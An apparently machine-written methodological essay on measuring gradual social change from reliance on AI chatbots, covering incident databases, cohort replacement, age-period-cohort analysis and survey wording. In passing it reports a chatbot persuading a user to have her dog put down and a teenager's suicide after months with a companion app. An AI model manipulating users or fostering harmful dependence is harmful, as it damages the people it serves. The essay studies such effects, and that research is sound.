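# Measuring gradual social change from everyday reliance on AI

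## Gradual change without incidents, and why incident records miss it

People now use AI systems, especially chatbots such as ChatGPT, for many things they used to do alone or with other people. They ask for advice about a quarrel or a job offer, and they talk to the chatbot when they are lonely. Some let it settle questions they would once have settled themselves. Social scientists can study whether these habits are changing the societies in which they spread, mostly with methods older than chatbots, such as surveys, usage records and experiments.

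A woman has argued with her sister and wonders whether to apologise. Five years ago she would have called a friend. Today she describes the argument to a chatbot, gets a sensible answer and apologises, and her sister is pleased. Nobody was harmed, no system malfunctioned, and a journalist would find nothing to report. The friend doesn't know that the woman would once have called her. If several million people do the same a few times a month, they may be confiding less in their friends, and their ideas about what calls for an apology may be drifting toward whatever the chatbot tends to recommend. No single conversation would show whether either change is happening.

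Any gradual social change from everyday reliance on AI would be an *eventless shift*, which is a change in what a population does, believes or values that builds up without any single event that someone could record as an incident. The term covers changes for better or worse.

Three behaviours could contribute to such a shift, and they need separate names because they may spread at different speeds and among different people. *AI companionship* means using an AI system for company, emotional support or a relationship, whether or not it was built for that. *Advice-seeking* means asking an AI system what to think or do about a personal matter while still making the decision oneself, as the woman with the sister did. *Delegated judgment* means letting the system make a decision or a moral evaluation that the person would otherwise have made. The woman would have delegated if she had asked the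 chatbot which sister was in the wrong and accepted its answer as final. The border between advice-seeking and delegation is blurry. Someone who asks for advice and follows it every time still acts for herself, but it is hard to say how much she still decides.

### How an incident gets into a database

Researchers who want real cases of harm from AI often turn to incident databases. One of the largest is the AI Incident Database, which Sean McGregor started and modeled on the accident records that helped make commercial flying safer. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), someone, often a past or present editor, submits a news report through a web form, and an editor reviews it before adding it to the database. In March 2025 the database held 962 incidents based on 4,743 reports.

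The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the current rules. An editor must be able to say what happened, to whom and in what setting. The harm or near harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without the AI system, and it must be more than a hypothetical risk, a routine inconvenience or a complaint about a product. If a source describes no harm tied to a specific event, the editors leave it out of the incident list. They keep a separate category, the "issue", for hazards and recurring concerns that do not yet have a qualifying event.

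The quarrel between the sisters fails these tests because nobody suffered. The shift as a whole would fail them even if it were harmful and people really were losing the habit of confiding in one another. No editor could say on what day this happened or to whom, and if a particular friendship weakened, nobody could show that the friends would have stayed close without the chatbot.

Relying on the press further limits which incidents the databases record. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 AI incidents with what companies disclose to investors, notes that such databases miss whatever goes unreported and over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. According to the AI Incident Database's own account of its history, readers should treat the collection as representative of "public incidents", not of all incidents.

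Other definitions of an incident would not help much. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main ones. AIAAIC, another public repository, requires a "sudden" event. The European Union's AI Act requires reporting of "serious incidents", such as a death, serious damage to someone's health or a breach of fundamental rights. California's law on frontier models is narrower still, covering incidents such as the theft of model weights that leads to injury. The OECD's definition is the broadest, because it includes a "circumstance or series of events" and counts harm to communities, but it too requires a harm. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem how to count harm that one model spreads across many people. They also point out that the companies running AI systems may be unable to detect diffuse effects, which leaves detection to the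 people affected. When a change happens gradually, without a distinct event, those people may not notice it either.

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) criticises existing frameworks for assessing incidents one at a time. It gives the example of the roughly 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users who, according to OpenAI's figures from 2025, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Each conversation might fall below any reporting threshold even though the total is alarming. European financial regulation already requires banks to group computer failures that share a root cause, and grouping cases of distress in a similar way seems a good idea. But it would not help in the sisters' case, because satisfactory advice is not even a small incident, so there would be nothing to add up.

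These databases can include some changes in society. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports that the editors do index harms that are spread over thousands of people and may be invisible in any one of them, though they find these cases the hardest to analyse and compare. Its example is a report that YouTube's recommendation system pushed videos about election fraud disproportionately to people who already doubted the result. That case involved a named company, a named system and an election. A slow change in how people seek advice could presumably be indexed in a similar way, but only after someone had measured it by other means and a newspaper had covered the measurement.

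### One case in 499

Little of this material gets into incident databases. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) examined all 499 incidents in the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC in which generative AI (the kind that produces text, images, audio or video) was at fault. Two authors coded each incident for up to two harms, and their final list had 41 kinds. Impersonation and identity theft came up 108 times and political manipulation 95 times, while over-reliance, addiction, and loss of autonomy or agency came up once each.

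The figure for autonomy is easy to misread because the paper also has a broad category named "Autonomy", which is the largest of all, with 178 cases. All but one of these are impersonations (108) or violations of copyright or likeness rights (69). The remaining case concerns a person's loss of agency. A related code, loss of creativity or critical thinking, has 19 cases and belongs to a wider group of social and cultural harms that includes disputes over AI images used in place of human artists' work and students who cheated.

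A single case is almost no evidence of how common over-reliance is. Coders would find one case in 499 if over-reliance were rare, but also if half of all adults relied too heavily on chatbots and no reporter ever came across an example dramatic enough to print. The coding rule could also hide cases. When an incident involved more than two harms, coders kept only the two most severe, so mild dependence would usually be left out if the others included fraud or death. Li and colleagues acknowledge that because both databases define an incident as a single event, harms that accumulate over time are unlikely to appear in them.

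This also matters for the paper's main finding. Most of the 499 incidents hurt people who had not used the AI system themselves, such as the subjects of faked images, and the paper concludes that users enjoy the benefits at little risk. In the preprint, Li and colleagues add that some cumulative harms (weakened critical thinking, psychological addiction, isolation) may fall largely on users. If those harms are common, harm could be divided quite differently between users and everyone else, and the incident data would not show it.

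In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) coded 1,331 incidents involving children and found 79 cases of addiction or compulsive use. That is about 6 percent, compared with 0.2 percent in the earlier study. The two studies sampled different incidents, so the gap does not show a thirtyfold rise. Jiao and colleagues looked only at minors and included older kinds of AI, such as TikTok's recommendation feed. They also drew 1,143 of their incidents from the OECD's incident monitor, which Li and colleagues had left out because it collects reports automatically and defines an incident more broadly. The comparison does show that dependence can enter an incident record once it becomes acute enough for a lawsuit or a news story.

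Even when gradual change ends in an incident, the record tends to leave out the gradual part. Jiao and colleagues discuss the case of a fourteen-year-old who, over several months, developed a relationship with a character on the companion app Character.AI and then died by suicide. They code the harm by its outcome, as loss of life. The months of companionship are reflected only in a second code, for the design failure behind the case. A child who formed the same attachment but had no crisis would not appear in the records. Jiao and colleagues warn that their ranking describes what surfaces in public reporting, and that dependence is under-reported because it builds up in private.

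Incident records are still useful for the purpose their founders intended. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has used the AI Incident Database to identify six mechanisms by which deploying AI leads to harm, and argues that tracking incidents helps governments spot new risks and respond faster. That seems right. But to find out whether a population is changing, researchers have to question or observe it, including the great majority to whom nothing newsworthy has happened.

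### Three ways for an average to move

Suppose adults in some country bring an average of ten personal questions a year to their friends, and fifteen years later the average is nine. At least three quite different histories could explain the drop.

The average number of times people ask friends each year may have fallen from ten to nine in several ways. Each person may now ask nine times instead of ten. Nine people in ten may ask as often as before, while the tenth has stopped asking friends altogether. Or the average could have fallen without anyone changing, if a fifth of the adults died over those years and the young people who replaced them ask only five times a year. Survey researchers call the process in which generations replace one another *cohort replacement*, and it can change a whole society even when no individual changes.

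The difference affects what to expect and whom to worry about. If a tenth of the population has stopped confiding in friends, those people may be in trouble, and the average does not show them. If the cause is generational replacement, the decline will probably continue for decades even if no one changes their habits.

Researchers distinguish such histories mainly with two survey designs. In a *repeated cross-section*, they ask a new sample of the population the same questions each time. This tracks the whole country well, including newcomers, but it doesn't follow individuals, so it shows only the net result when some people move up and others move down. In a *panel*, researchers question the same people two or more times, in rounds called *waves*, which can show who changed and in which direction. But a panel that recruits nobody new gradually becomes a study of people who were adults when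 it began, and misses the young.

Differences between age groups are also hard to interpret. Suppose a survey finds that 20-year-olds ask chatbots for personal advice far more often than 60-year-olds. This could be an *age effect*, a difference that comes from how old people are, regardless of when they were born. Young people may ask more because less in their lives is decided, and ask less as they settle down. It could also be a *cohort effect*, a lasting difference between people born at different times. People who grew up with chatbots may keep the habit for life. There may also be a *period effect* on top of either one, a change that reaches people of all ages at about the same time, as when a much better or cheaper product comes out and both students and grandparents start using it.

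If the difference between age groups is purely an age effect, today's twenty-year-olds will behave like today's sixty-year-olds in forty years, and the national average need not change. If it is a cohort effect, the average will rise for half a century. A single survey is not enough to distinguish the two, so researchers have studied the problem with long series of surveys. The standard example is research on the decline of religion.

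### Change and harm

An incident database includes harm in its definition of an incident, so every entry has already been judged harmful. Li and colleagues include a case in which a chatbot persuaded a user to have her dog put down. They could not tell from the reports whether this was the wrong decision, but their method required them to imagine the worst case, so they coded the decision as wrong. That convention may be reasonable for a catalogue of risks, but a study of social change that used it would assume changes were harmful before examining them.

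A shift toward asking AI systems for advice may be welcome, since some people who now ask a chatbot used to ask nobody, and others got bad advice from friends. It may be neutral, as most changes in manners are. Or it may be bad in ways that take years to appear, if people get out of practice at working through hard decisions or if friendships weaken because friends ask each other for advice less. Judging which of these is true takes separate evidence about consequences and some view of what is worth keeping, as well as a measurement of the shift's size.

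Asking people whether they are happy with the change is useful but does not settle whether it is good, because the people who answer have themselves changed. Someone who has come to prefer a chatbot's company will probably call this an improvement. She may be right, but she is judging by her current standards, and her earlier self might have been dismayed. Dismay among people who have not changed is also weak evidence of harm. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe in *Gradual Disempowerment* that culture shapes preferences as well as reflecting them, and that the modern Western idea of individual freedom as a source of human flourishing would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier cultures. Few people who hold that idea today see this as a reason to abandon it.

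*Gradual Disempowerment* nonetheless warns of a danger. It argues that economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well partly because they needed human work and participation, and that this support will weaken as AI systems replace people in one role after another, even without a sudden takeover. The paper describes a world in which AI systems serve widely as advisors, partners and therapists as "not obviously bad in and of itself". Its concern is that people in such a world would be far less able to steer where their culture goes.

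Kulveit and colleagues suggest ways to measure whether that ability is shrinking. Their measures are for whole societies, whereas Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has looked for signs of disempowerment in individual conversations. For the economy, they would track AI's share of national output as a category separate from both labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the amount those systems spend without supervision. For politics, they suggest tracking the complexity of legislation, as a rough sign of whether people can still follow it; AI's role in courts, policy-making and security services; and how far traditional democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes. For culture, they propose measuring the proportion of widely consumed content made by people rather than machines, and the "prevalence and depth" of relationships between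 humans and AI systems. They would also test how well the leading models can move people emotionally, persuade them or invent new ideologies.

The paper proposes these measures but reports no values for them. It acknowledges that many of the systems in question have no external reference point for judging how well they serve people, and it leaves open how to distinguish AI that extends a person's abilities from AI that displaces her influence. Some of the measures are also much closer to use than others. A survey could estimate the prevalence of AI companionship fairly soon, given an agreed question. Depth is harder to measure, because hours of use would rank a lonely insomniac above someone who consults a chatbot for ten minutes before every important decision, and it is not clear that the insomniac has handed over more to AI.

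## Repeated surveys: separating age, period and generation

American religion declined for decades before most scholars agreed that it was declining. Sociologists had long argued about the secularization thesis, which holds that modernisation tends to undermine religious belief and practice. Critics of the thesis cited the United States, a modern and devout country where the yearly survey figures looked nearly flat. In 1989 the sociologist Andrew Greeley reviewed those figures and concluded that most fitted a model of stability. As late as 2007, Stanley Presser and Mark Chaves found no overall trend in churchgoing between 1990 and 2006.

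Chaves later argued that there had been a decline after all. Voas and Chaves (2015), in *Is the United States a Counterexample to the Secularization Thesis?*, trace it to people born early in the twentieth century and suggest that earlier researchers missed it because it was slow and they had too few years of data. Their main American source is the General Social Survey, a repeated cross-section that has run every year or two since 1972, usually with 1,500 to 3,000 adults.

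The share of people who said they attended religious services at least once a month fell by about 9 percentage points between 1988 and 2014, or a third of a point a year. In samples of 1,500, sampling error typically moves such a figure by nearly 2 points from one survey to the next, so differences between neighbouring years would have been mostly noise.

### How the decline came to light

Voas and Chaves used three American measures: a strong or somewhat strong attachment to a religion, attendance at least monthly, and choosing the most confident of six statements about God, that he exists and that one has no doubts about it. They preferred monthly to weekly attendance because someone who drops from every Sunday to every other Sunday has not left the congregation. For comparison, they used surveys from Britain and Canada and census tables from Australia and New Zealand.

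They grouped people by decade of birth and drew a line for each group, showing how religious it was in each survey. If adults were losing their faith, the lines would slope downward. If generations were replacing one another, each line would run roughly level, with the later-born groups lower. Britain shows the second pattern very clearly. The share of people with a religion fell by about 20 points between 1983 and 2013, yet hardly any generation changed its level.

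The American generations also differ widely in religion. In 2014, 68 percent of people aged 65 and over had no doubt that God exists, compared with 45 percent of those aged 18 to 30. Some religious affiliation was claimed by 94 percent of Americans born before 1935 and 71 percent of those born after 1975.

To measure how much of the decline came from replacement, Voas and Chaves fitted an equation in which religiousness depends on the year of the survey and the year of birth. The first slope is the yearly change among people with the same birth year, and the second is the difference, within a single survey, between people born one year apart. For monthly attendance since 1988, the first slope was 0.008 points a year, or a rise of 0.2 points over 26 years. The second was −0.395 points for each later year of birth. The average birth year of the adults in the survey moved forward by 23.1 years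 over the same period, so replacement accounts for a fall of 9.1 points, compared with an observed fall of 9.2.

The table gives the American results from Voas and Chaves, in percentage points. The two components don't add up exactly to the observed change because the equation smooths the data.

| Measure | Years | Observed change | Change within cohorts | Cohort replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
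| Strong affiliation | 1974–2014 | −5.6 | +12.3 | −18.1 |
| Strong affiliation | 1988–2014 | −7.7 | +2.3 | −11.2 |
| Monthly attendance | 1973–2014 | −9.3 | +4.9 | −14.7 |
| Monthly attendance | 1988–2014 | −9.2 | +0.2 | −9.1 |
| No doubt that God exists | 1988–2014 | −7.6 | −0.2 | −7.9 |

The first row explains why the national figures looked so stable. Generational replacement alone would have lowered strong affiliation by 18 points in forty years, but it fell by less than 6 because adults of all generations became more attached to their religion over the same period. Most of that increase happened between about 1978 and 1988, when strong affiliation rose by around 10 points in every birth cohort. A researcher who looked only at the national average could reasonably have concluded that little was changing.

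Voas and Chaves argue that the decline continues because less religious parents bring up less religious children, though they do not claim to know what started it. Of Americans born before 1935, 72 percent said they had gone to services nearly every week at the age of 11 or 12, compared with 58 percent of those born since 1965.

### A dispute over two percentage points

Schnabel and Bock (2017) accepted that average religiosity was falling but argued that only moderate religion was in decline. They thought intense religion was holding steady, by which they meant strong affiliation, very frequent practice, evangelicalism and the belief that the Bible is literally true. If they were right, the country's average fell because fewer people were moderately religious, while the devout minority did not shrink.

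Voas and Chaves (2018) replied in *Even Intense Religiosity Is Declining in the United States* that the devout minority was shrinking too, and that Schnabel and Bock's methods were not sensitive enough to detect very slow change. Schnabel and Bock (2018) answered in the same issue of the journal with *The Continuing Persistence of Intense Religion in the United States*. Much of the disagreement resulted from modelling choices.

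The most important of these was the use of a straight line. Intense religion rose in the early 1980s, during Reagan's presidency, and then fell back. Because this rise and fall came early in the series, a straight line fitted to all the years will tilt downward even if the level was the same before and after. When Schnabel and Bock added a term for the years 1980 to 1988, the downward trends in strong affiliation and in attending several times a week were no longer statistically significant. Daily prayer and evangelical affiliation were rising.

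Schnabel and Bock also objected to leaving out immigrants. Voas and Chaves had studied only people born in the United States, to avoid comparing an earlier population with few immigrants to a later one with many. They were guarding against *composition change*, a shift in who or what is in the data, which can move an average even if no group within it has changed. The choice affected one result, belief in a literal Bible, which declined among the native-born but held steady when Schnabel and Bock included immigrants. Both versions seem legitimate to me because they answer different questions, whether families already in the country are changing and whether the country as a whole is changing.

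The two sides also disagreed about what counts as intense religion. Voas and Chaves had proposed certainty about God's existence as a further measure. Schnabel and Bock pointed out that this would class well over half of Americans as intensely religious, which is implausibly high.

The decline they were arguing about was small. In the model with the Reagan term, each year multiplied the odds of strong affiliation by 0.998, which would take a share of 40 percent in 1974 down to about 38 percent in 2016. In a comment posted beneath Schnabel and Bock's reply, Chaves and Voas wrote that the declines were too slow for each one to pass a significance test, and that very slow decline is still decline. Schnabel and Bock responded by encouraging people to read both papers and judge for themselves.

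Chaves and Voas are right that a result short of significance is not evidence of stability. But a fall of two points in four decades is so small that whether it exists depends on how one treats the 1980s. Even with more than 50,000 interviews, the decline in intense religion remains doubtful, although the decline in average religiosity is secure. A survey series on AI that happened to begin during a burst of enthusiasm would lead to the same dispute about its early years.

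### How fast replacement can move an average

Adult life lasts roughly sixty years, so about 1.6 percent of a country's adults die each year and a similar number of young people come of age. If the newcomers and the people they replace differ by 30 percentage points on some habit, the national average moves by 1.6 percent of 30 points, or about 0.5 points a year.

Whether a survey can detect that depends on its size. Researchers commonly want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change, known as 80 percent power, while accepting a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. For two simple random samples of *n* people each and a share near 50 percent, the smallest gap that meets this standard is about

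2.8 × √(0.5 / *n*).

With 1,000 people in each sample, the gap has to be 6.3 points to be detectable, and generational replacement takes 13 years to produce it at 0.48 points a year. With 10,000 people in each sample, the gap has to be 2 points, which takes about four years. The 2024 General Social Survey had about 3,300 people in its main sample, and with samples of that size it would take around seven years.

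These figures are optimistic. Interviewers often work in clusters of neighbouring households, and neighbours resemble one another, so 1,000 interviews may provide only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. The 30-point difference is also optimistic. If newcomers differ from the people they replace by only 10 points, the wait triples, to 39 years with samples of 1,000 and about 12 years with samples of 10,000. Surveying every year and fitting a trend to all the answers is somewhat faster than comparing two end points. With 1,000 people a year and the original 30-point difference, it takes about ten years instead of thirteen, but requires more than five times as many interviews.

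Comparing generations directly is much quicker. If a survey includes 200 people in their twenties and 200 in their seventies, a 30-point difference between them will be clear immediately. But the difference could be either an age effect or a cohort effect.

### Why more data cannot separate the three effects

Suppose some behaviour changes by *a* points for each year of age, *p* points for each calendar year and *c* points for each later year of birth. A researcher would like to know all three slopes, but they are hard to separate because a person's year of birth equals the calendar year minus their age.

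If a set of age, period and cohort slopes fits the data well, adding any number *k* to the age and cohort slopes and subtracting *k* from the period slope gives another set that fits exactly as well. For a 30-year-old in 2026, born in 1996, the prediction changes by 30*k* − 2026*k* + 1996*k*, which is zero. The changes cancel for everyone else too, so the data cannot show which set is correct. Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Bounding Analyses of Age-Period-Cohort Effects*, stress that this problem is different from sampling error. Surveying the entire population every year would not solve it.

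Some combinations of the slopes have definite values because *k* cancels out. People born in the same year grow older as the calendar advances, so following them gives *a* + *p*. Comparing this year's 30-year-olds with those of ten years ago holds age constant and gives *p* + *c*. A single survey holds the period constant, and the difference it shows between people born a year apart is *c* − *a*. Following the same individuals in a panel does not solve the problem, though some researchers believe it does. Fosse and Winship (2019) explain in *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data* that a panel of people born in the same year gives only *a* + *p*.

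In the research on religion, Voas and Chaves estimated two slopes, *a* + *p* and *c* − *a*. For monthly attendance since 1988, these were roughly zero and −0.4. If age has no effect, then period has none either, and each later year of birth lowers attendance by 0.4 points. But if ageing raises attendance by 0.2 points a year, then *p* and *c* are both about −0.2, so period effects lower everyone's attendance by about as much as ageing raises it. Both accounts fit the surveys equally well. Schnabel and Bock were making this point when they complained that their opponents had assumed away the effect of age. Marriage, children, retirement or illness might turn a moderate believer into a fervent one.

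Voas and Chaves acknowledge that they are relying on judgment here, and they give several reasons for it. Age and period effects would have to cancel almost perfectly for decades, and in several countries at once. Upbringing is a simple explanation for lasting differences between generations, whereas nobody has observed ageing and social change constantly pushing individuals in opposite directions. The gaps between neighbouring generations also vary in size, which steady opposing effects would not produce. And events such as marriage and retirement come at particular times of life, so they should leave visible bends in the lines, but there are none. I find this persuasive against a large age effect, but these arguments could easily miss a small one.

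The last comment from Chaves and Voas has the same problem. They pointed to a graph in which strong affiliation gradually declines within each age group, and took this as a sign of cohort change. But the trend within a fixed age group is *p* + *c*, so a period effect that affected all generations equally would produce the same decline.

For decades methodologists have looked for a statistical technique that would settle such questions automatically. Norval Glenn, who wrote a textbook on cohort analysis, called the search one of the "most bizarre instances in the history of science". Fosse and Winship show that any technique that produces a single answer must select one of the equally good solutions, often by a rule that has nothing to do with society. The intrinsic estimator, a recently popular method, selects the solution whose slopes are closest to zero. The choice of method can change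 the conclusion. In 2010 the sociologist Philip Schwadel found no substantial differences between cohorts in how often Americans attend religious services. A year later he used another method and concluded that differences between cohorts were the main reason for the decline in attendance.

### Narrowing the range

Fosse and Winship propose estimating ranges for the age, period and generation slopes instead of single values. The data fix certain combinations of these slopes, so a researcher who can justify limits on one can derive limits on the other two.

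As an example with invented figures, suppose several years of surveys measure the share of people who ask a chatbot for personal advice every month. Among people born in the same year, the share rises by 2 percentage points a year, so *a* + *p* = 2. In any single survey, the share is 0.5 points higher for each later year of birth, so *c* − *a* = 0.5, and 20-year-olds are 20 points ahead of 60-year-olds.

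If growing older either makes no difference to advice-seeking or reduces it by at most 0.3 points a year, then *a* lies between −0.3 and 0. The period slope, 2 − *a*, is then between 2 and 2.3, and the cohort slope, 0.5 + *a*, is between 0.2 and 0.5. Most of the growth is therefore a period effect that reaches everyone, and this would hold under quite different assumptions about age. The 20-point gap between the young and the old is harder to interpret, because a lasting difference between generations could account for anywhere from 8 to 20 points of it. The rest will disappear as the young grow older.

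The second conclusion depends on the limit of 0.3. If ageing could reduce advice-seeking by as much as 0.6 points a year, the cohort slope could lie anywhere between −0.1 and 0.5, and the researcher could no longer be sure that the younger generation has any lasting inclination to ask chatbots. An advantage of the method is that readers can see this assumption and substitute their own.

Assumptions about the shape of an effect can also limit its possible slope. The identification problem affects only the straight-line part of each effect, and the data reveal the bends. In one of Fosse and Winship's simulated examples, the bends in the age effect include a drop of 2 units between neighbouring age groups. If we assume that the whole effect never falls with age, the straight-line part must rise by at least 2 units per group to offset that drop. This assumption is reasonable for some cancers.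 It is much less clear what shape to expect for chatbot use over a lifetime, because nobody has yet had access to chatbots for a whole lifetime.

### What four years of chatbots can reveal

Young adults use AI systems more than older adults do. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so people who started using it at 20 are now 24, and nobody can yet observe whether they will keep the habit into their thirties or middle age.

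Repeated surveys would ordinarily help with this, but chatbots have improved every year and spread to people of all ages. If the habit belonged to youth and nothing else changed, people would use chatbots less as they left their early twenties, and a few years of data would start to show it. But a 24-year-old who is growing out of the habit may still use a chatbot more than she did at 20 because the chatbot is so much better, and the surveys record only the combined effect.

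Fosse and Winship note that all the equally good solutions give the same forecast if every trend continues in a straight line. But the period effect of a new technology cannot continue in a straight line, because sooner or later nearly everyone who wants the technology has it. Suppose the period effect stops in the invented example. If *a* is zero, today's users keep their habit, and replacement goes on raising the national average by half a point a year. If *a* is −0.3, people drop the habit at a rate of 3 points a decade as they age, and the average rises by only 0.2 points a year. So the data are least informative about the time after the novelty has worn off, when we would most like to know how far a society has changed.

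Defining AI cohorts by age at first exposure does not separate the effects of age, period and generation. For everyone alive when chatbots arrived in late 2022, age at arrival is another way of stating year of birth, which still equals survey year minus current age. Some researchers may prefer this definition because someone who was 8 at the time will have learned to handle quarrels and crushes with a chatbot at hand, while someone who was 50 had learned long before.

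If early exposure to AI leaves a mark, the cohort effect should bend around the people who were teenagers in 2022, and survey data can reveal such a bend. A bend that belongs to a stage of life stays at the same age in every survey, say 24, while one that belongs to a generation moves up a year every year, from 24 in 2026 to 34 in 2036. In a rough precedent from the Australian census, the largest early drop in religious affiliation came among people born between 1947 and 1956, who entered adolescence in or near the 1960s. The drawback is that researchers must wait about ten years to see a bend move by ten years of age.

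Researchers could make the stronger assumption that exposure in middle age has no generational effect. The gap between people who were 45 and people who were 65 in 2022 would then be due to age alone, and the other slopes could be calculated from it. I doubt this assumption is safe, because the younger group had used computers for much more of their working lives. Researchers could also ask people when they first used a chatbot, which varies even among those born in the same year. But early adopters differ from late ones in many other ways, and people misremember dates.

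Period effects may also differ by age. The standard model assumes that the events of a given year affect everyone equally, which would not be true of a companion app popular with fifteen-year-olds but unknown to pensioners. Religious affiliation changed unevenly in this way. Americans of all generations gave it up from about 1990, but the younger ones did so more, and in New Zealand the differences between birth cohorts widened in the later censuses. Fosse and Winship warn that each such interaction adds another unknown to a model that already has one too many. A shock that mainly affects the young looks at first exactly like a difference between generations. It becomes a cohort effect only if it lasts, and panels are better suited to finding out whether changes in individuals last.

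### Series that began before late 2022

The lack of old data on chatbot use hardly matters, because very few people confided in chatbots before late 2022. But old data are essential for studying the things that chatbots might change, such as friendship and trust, because a survey run today can't replace one from 2019 that asked people how often they saw their friends.

For the United States, the obvious candidate is again the General Social Survey. Since 1972 it has included a question on whether most people can be trusted, and soon afterwards it added questions on how often people spend an evening with friends, relatives or neighbours. But the survey's method changed at almost the same time as everyday use of AI spread. According to *What's New in 2024*, interviewers worked face to face until 2018, the pandemic forced the survey onto the web in 2021, and since 2022 respondents have answered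 in person, online or occasionally by telephone. The organisers ask everyone who reports results from 2021, 2022 or 2024 to warn readers that apparent changes may come from the new methods.

Such breaks can be large. Between 2018 and 2021 the share of respondents with no religion rose by 5 points, possibly in part because older and more religious people were less willing to answer online. At the speed worked out above, cohort replacement would take ten years to move an average that far. A difference in trust or sociability between 2018 and 2024 would therefore be very weak evidence that chatbots had an effect.

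In 2022 and 2024 the organisers randomly chose whether to offer people the web questionnaire or a face-to-face interview first, which lets researchers estimate how much the method affects the answers. The two rounds also share a design, so 2022 can serve as a baseline for later rounds. With samples the size of those in 2024, however, researchers could not detect change at the pace of generational replacement until about 2029.

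The survey's new questions on AI are of limited use here. In 2024 it included a module on digital societies from the International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), through which national surveys in many countries field the same questions. ISSP's *Final Source Questionnaire 2024 Digital Societies I* (2023) includes items on whether people worry that AI will take over many jobs and how comfortable they would be with a robot surgeon or a driverless car, but none on using AI for company, advice or decisions. The closest item, about having to communicate with an AI instead of a real person, was optional for participating countries. The drafting group finished the questionnaire in August 2023, when it was probably hard to foresee how many people would soon discuss personal matters, such as their marriages, with chatbots.

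Two questions elsewhere in the module may prove more valuable. Internet users rated how much they agreed that they would feel lonely without the internet, and that they were more comfortable meeting people online than in person. The module was new in 2024, so these answers date from fairly early in the spread of chatbots, though not from before it. The General Social Survey also ran a follow-up study between August and October 2025 with questions on social networks. It reached 1,065 people, enough by the earlier arithmetic to detect a change of about 6 points if someone repeats the study.

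The European Social Survey may have the best baseline for the sisters' quarrel described at the start. Since 2002 it has covered much of Europe about every two years, with questions on trust, on how often people meet socially with friends, relatives or colleagues, and on whether they have anyone with whom they can discuss intimate and personal matters. If people now confide in chatbots some of what they would have told other people, answers to the last question might change. A national sample is often no more than about 2,000 people, but pooling countries gives tens of thousands, so researchers can detect a change considerably sooner if the countries are moving in the same direction.

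The World Values Survey reaches much further. It has run since 1981 and covered 120 countries, according to the Policy Institute at King's in *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*, and its topics include trust in other people and confidence in institutions. Its rounds are several years apart. The eighth began in January 2024 and was due to continue through 2026. A country surveyed in early 2024 will appear in the same round as one surveyed in late 2026, although AI had spread much further by the time of the second survey. The British interviews fall in 2026 and use a *probability sample*, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection.

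In the American Time Use Survey, which began in 2003, respondents report what they did the previous day, when, and who was with them. Time-use diaries of this kind helped document the fall in churchgoing from about 40 percent in 1965 to 27 percent in 1993. They could show whether people are spending less time with friends, but they are less likely to show why, because an evening's conversation with a chatbot will probably be recorded as time alone on a computer or phone.

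Surveys designed around AI are only now starting. *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* (Lau and Nugroho) reports that Gallup is measuring awareness, use and attitudes in more than 140 countries in its 2026 World Poll, because no standardised global data existed. The *Report of the EGH subgroup on measuring artificial intelligence* (2025), from an expert group at the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for communications technology, recommends that national statistical offices adopt a common concept of AI in household surveys. These efforts will produce good figures on who uses AI, but there are no earlier figures to compare them with, and the older survey series contain almost nothing on AI use. To find out whether people who confide in chatbots are also the ones who now see less of their friends, researchers need to ask the same respondents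 about both. The cheapest way would be to add one or two questions about using AI for advice and company to the surveys that already cover trust and friendship.

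## Question wording and the changing meaning of "AI"

Survey results on AI use have so far depended heavily on question wording, which matters to anyone adding a question about AI to an old survey. In February 2026, 10 percent of American adults said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice. In May, another survey classed 27 percent of American internet users as "AI companion users". In a British sample in 2025, 33 percent reported a similar range of uses over a year, but only 4 percent reported daily use. In the summer of 2026, Gallup found that 33 percent of people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries had used AI for companionship, while 68 percent had asked it for advice.

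The difference in definitions could entirely explain why the later American figure for AI companionship is nearly three times the one from three months earlier.

### What each survey counted

The 10 percent comes from Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults. Pew first asked whether they ever used a chatbot "like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot", and 49 percent said yes. It then gave only those people a list of purposes and asked, "Do you ever use artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots for the following?" Of this group, 20 percent said yes to "For emotional support or advice" (10 percent of all adults) and 8 percent to "For companionship" (4 percent of all adults). Pew set no time limit, so respondents had to decide what "ever use" meant.

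The 27 percent comes from *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center. It counted people who used AI language models at least occasionally and had used them in the past six months for any of seven purposes: entertaining themselves, sharing thoughts and experiences, getting advice on personal matters, having company when lonely, discussing feelings, role-playing situations, or romantic chat. Under this definition, someone who had only asked ChatGPT for silly poems would qualify. The Center's announcement of the result (2026) described this group as having "significant emotional or social interactions" with AI, which is a much stronger claim than the definition supports.

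In the detailed results that Rainie and Husser (2026) published under the same title, 66 percent of the group had used AI for entertainment, 38 percent for personal advice and 20 percent out of loneliness, or about 18, 10 and 5 percent of all the internet users surveyed. Pew's nearest equivalents are 25 percent for fun or entertainment, 10 percent for emotional support or advice and 4 percent for companionship. If Pew had combined its three uses into one category, as Elon did with its seven, the total would have been between 25 percent (if everyone who sought support or company also used chatbots for fun) and 39 percent (if nobody had more than one of these uses), a range that includes Elon's 27 percent.

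The close match on advice and loneliness may still be partly luck, because the questions differ and Elon's respondents came from an *opt-in panel* (people who volunteer to answer surveys), whereas Pew recruits at random.

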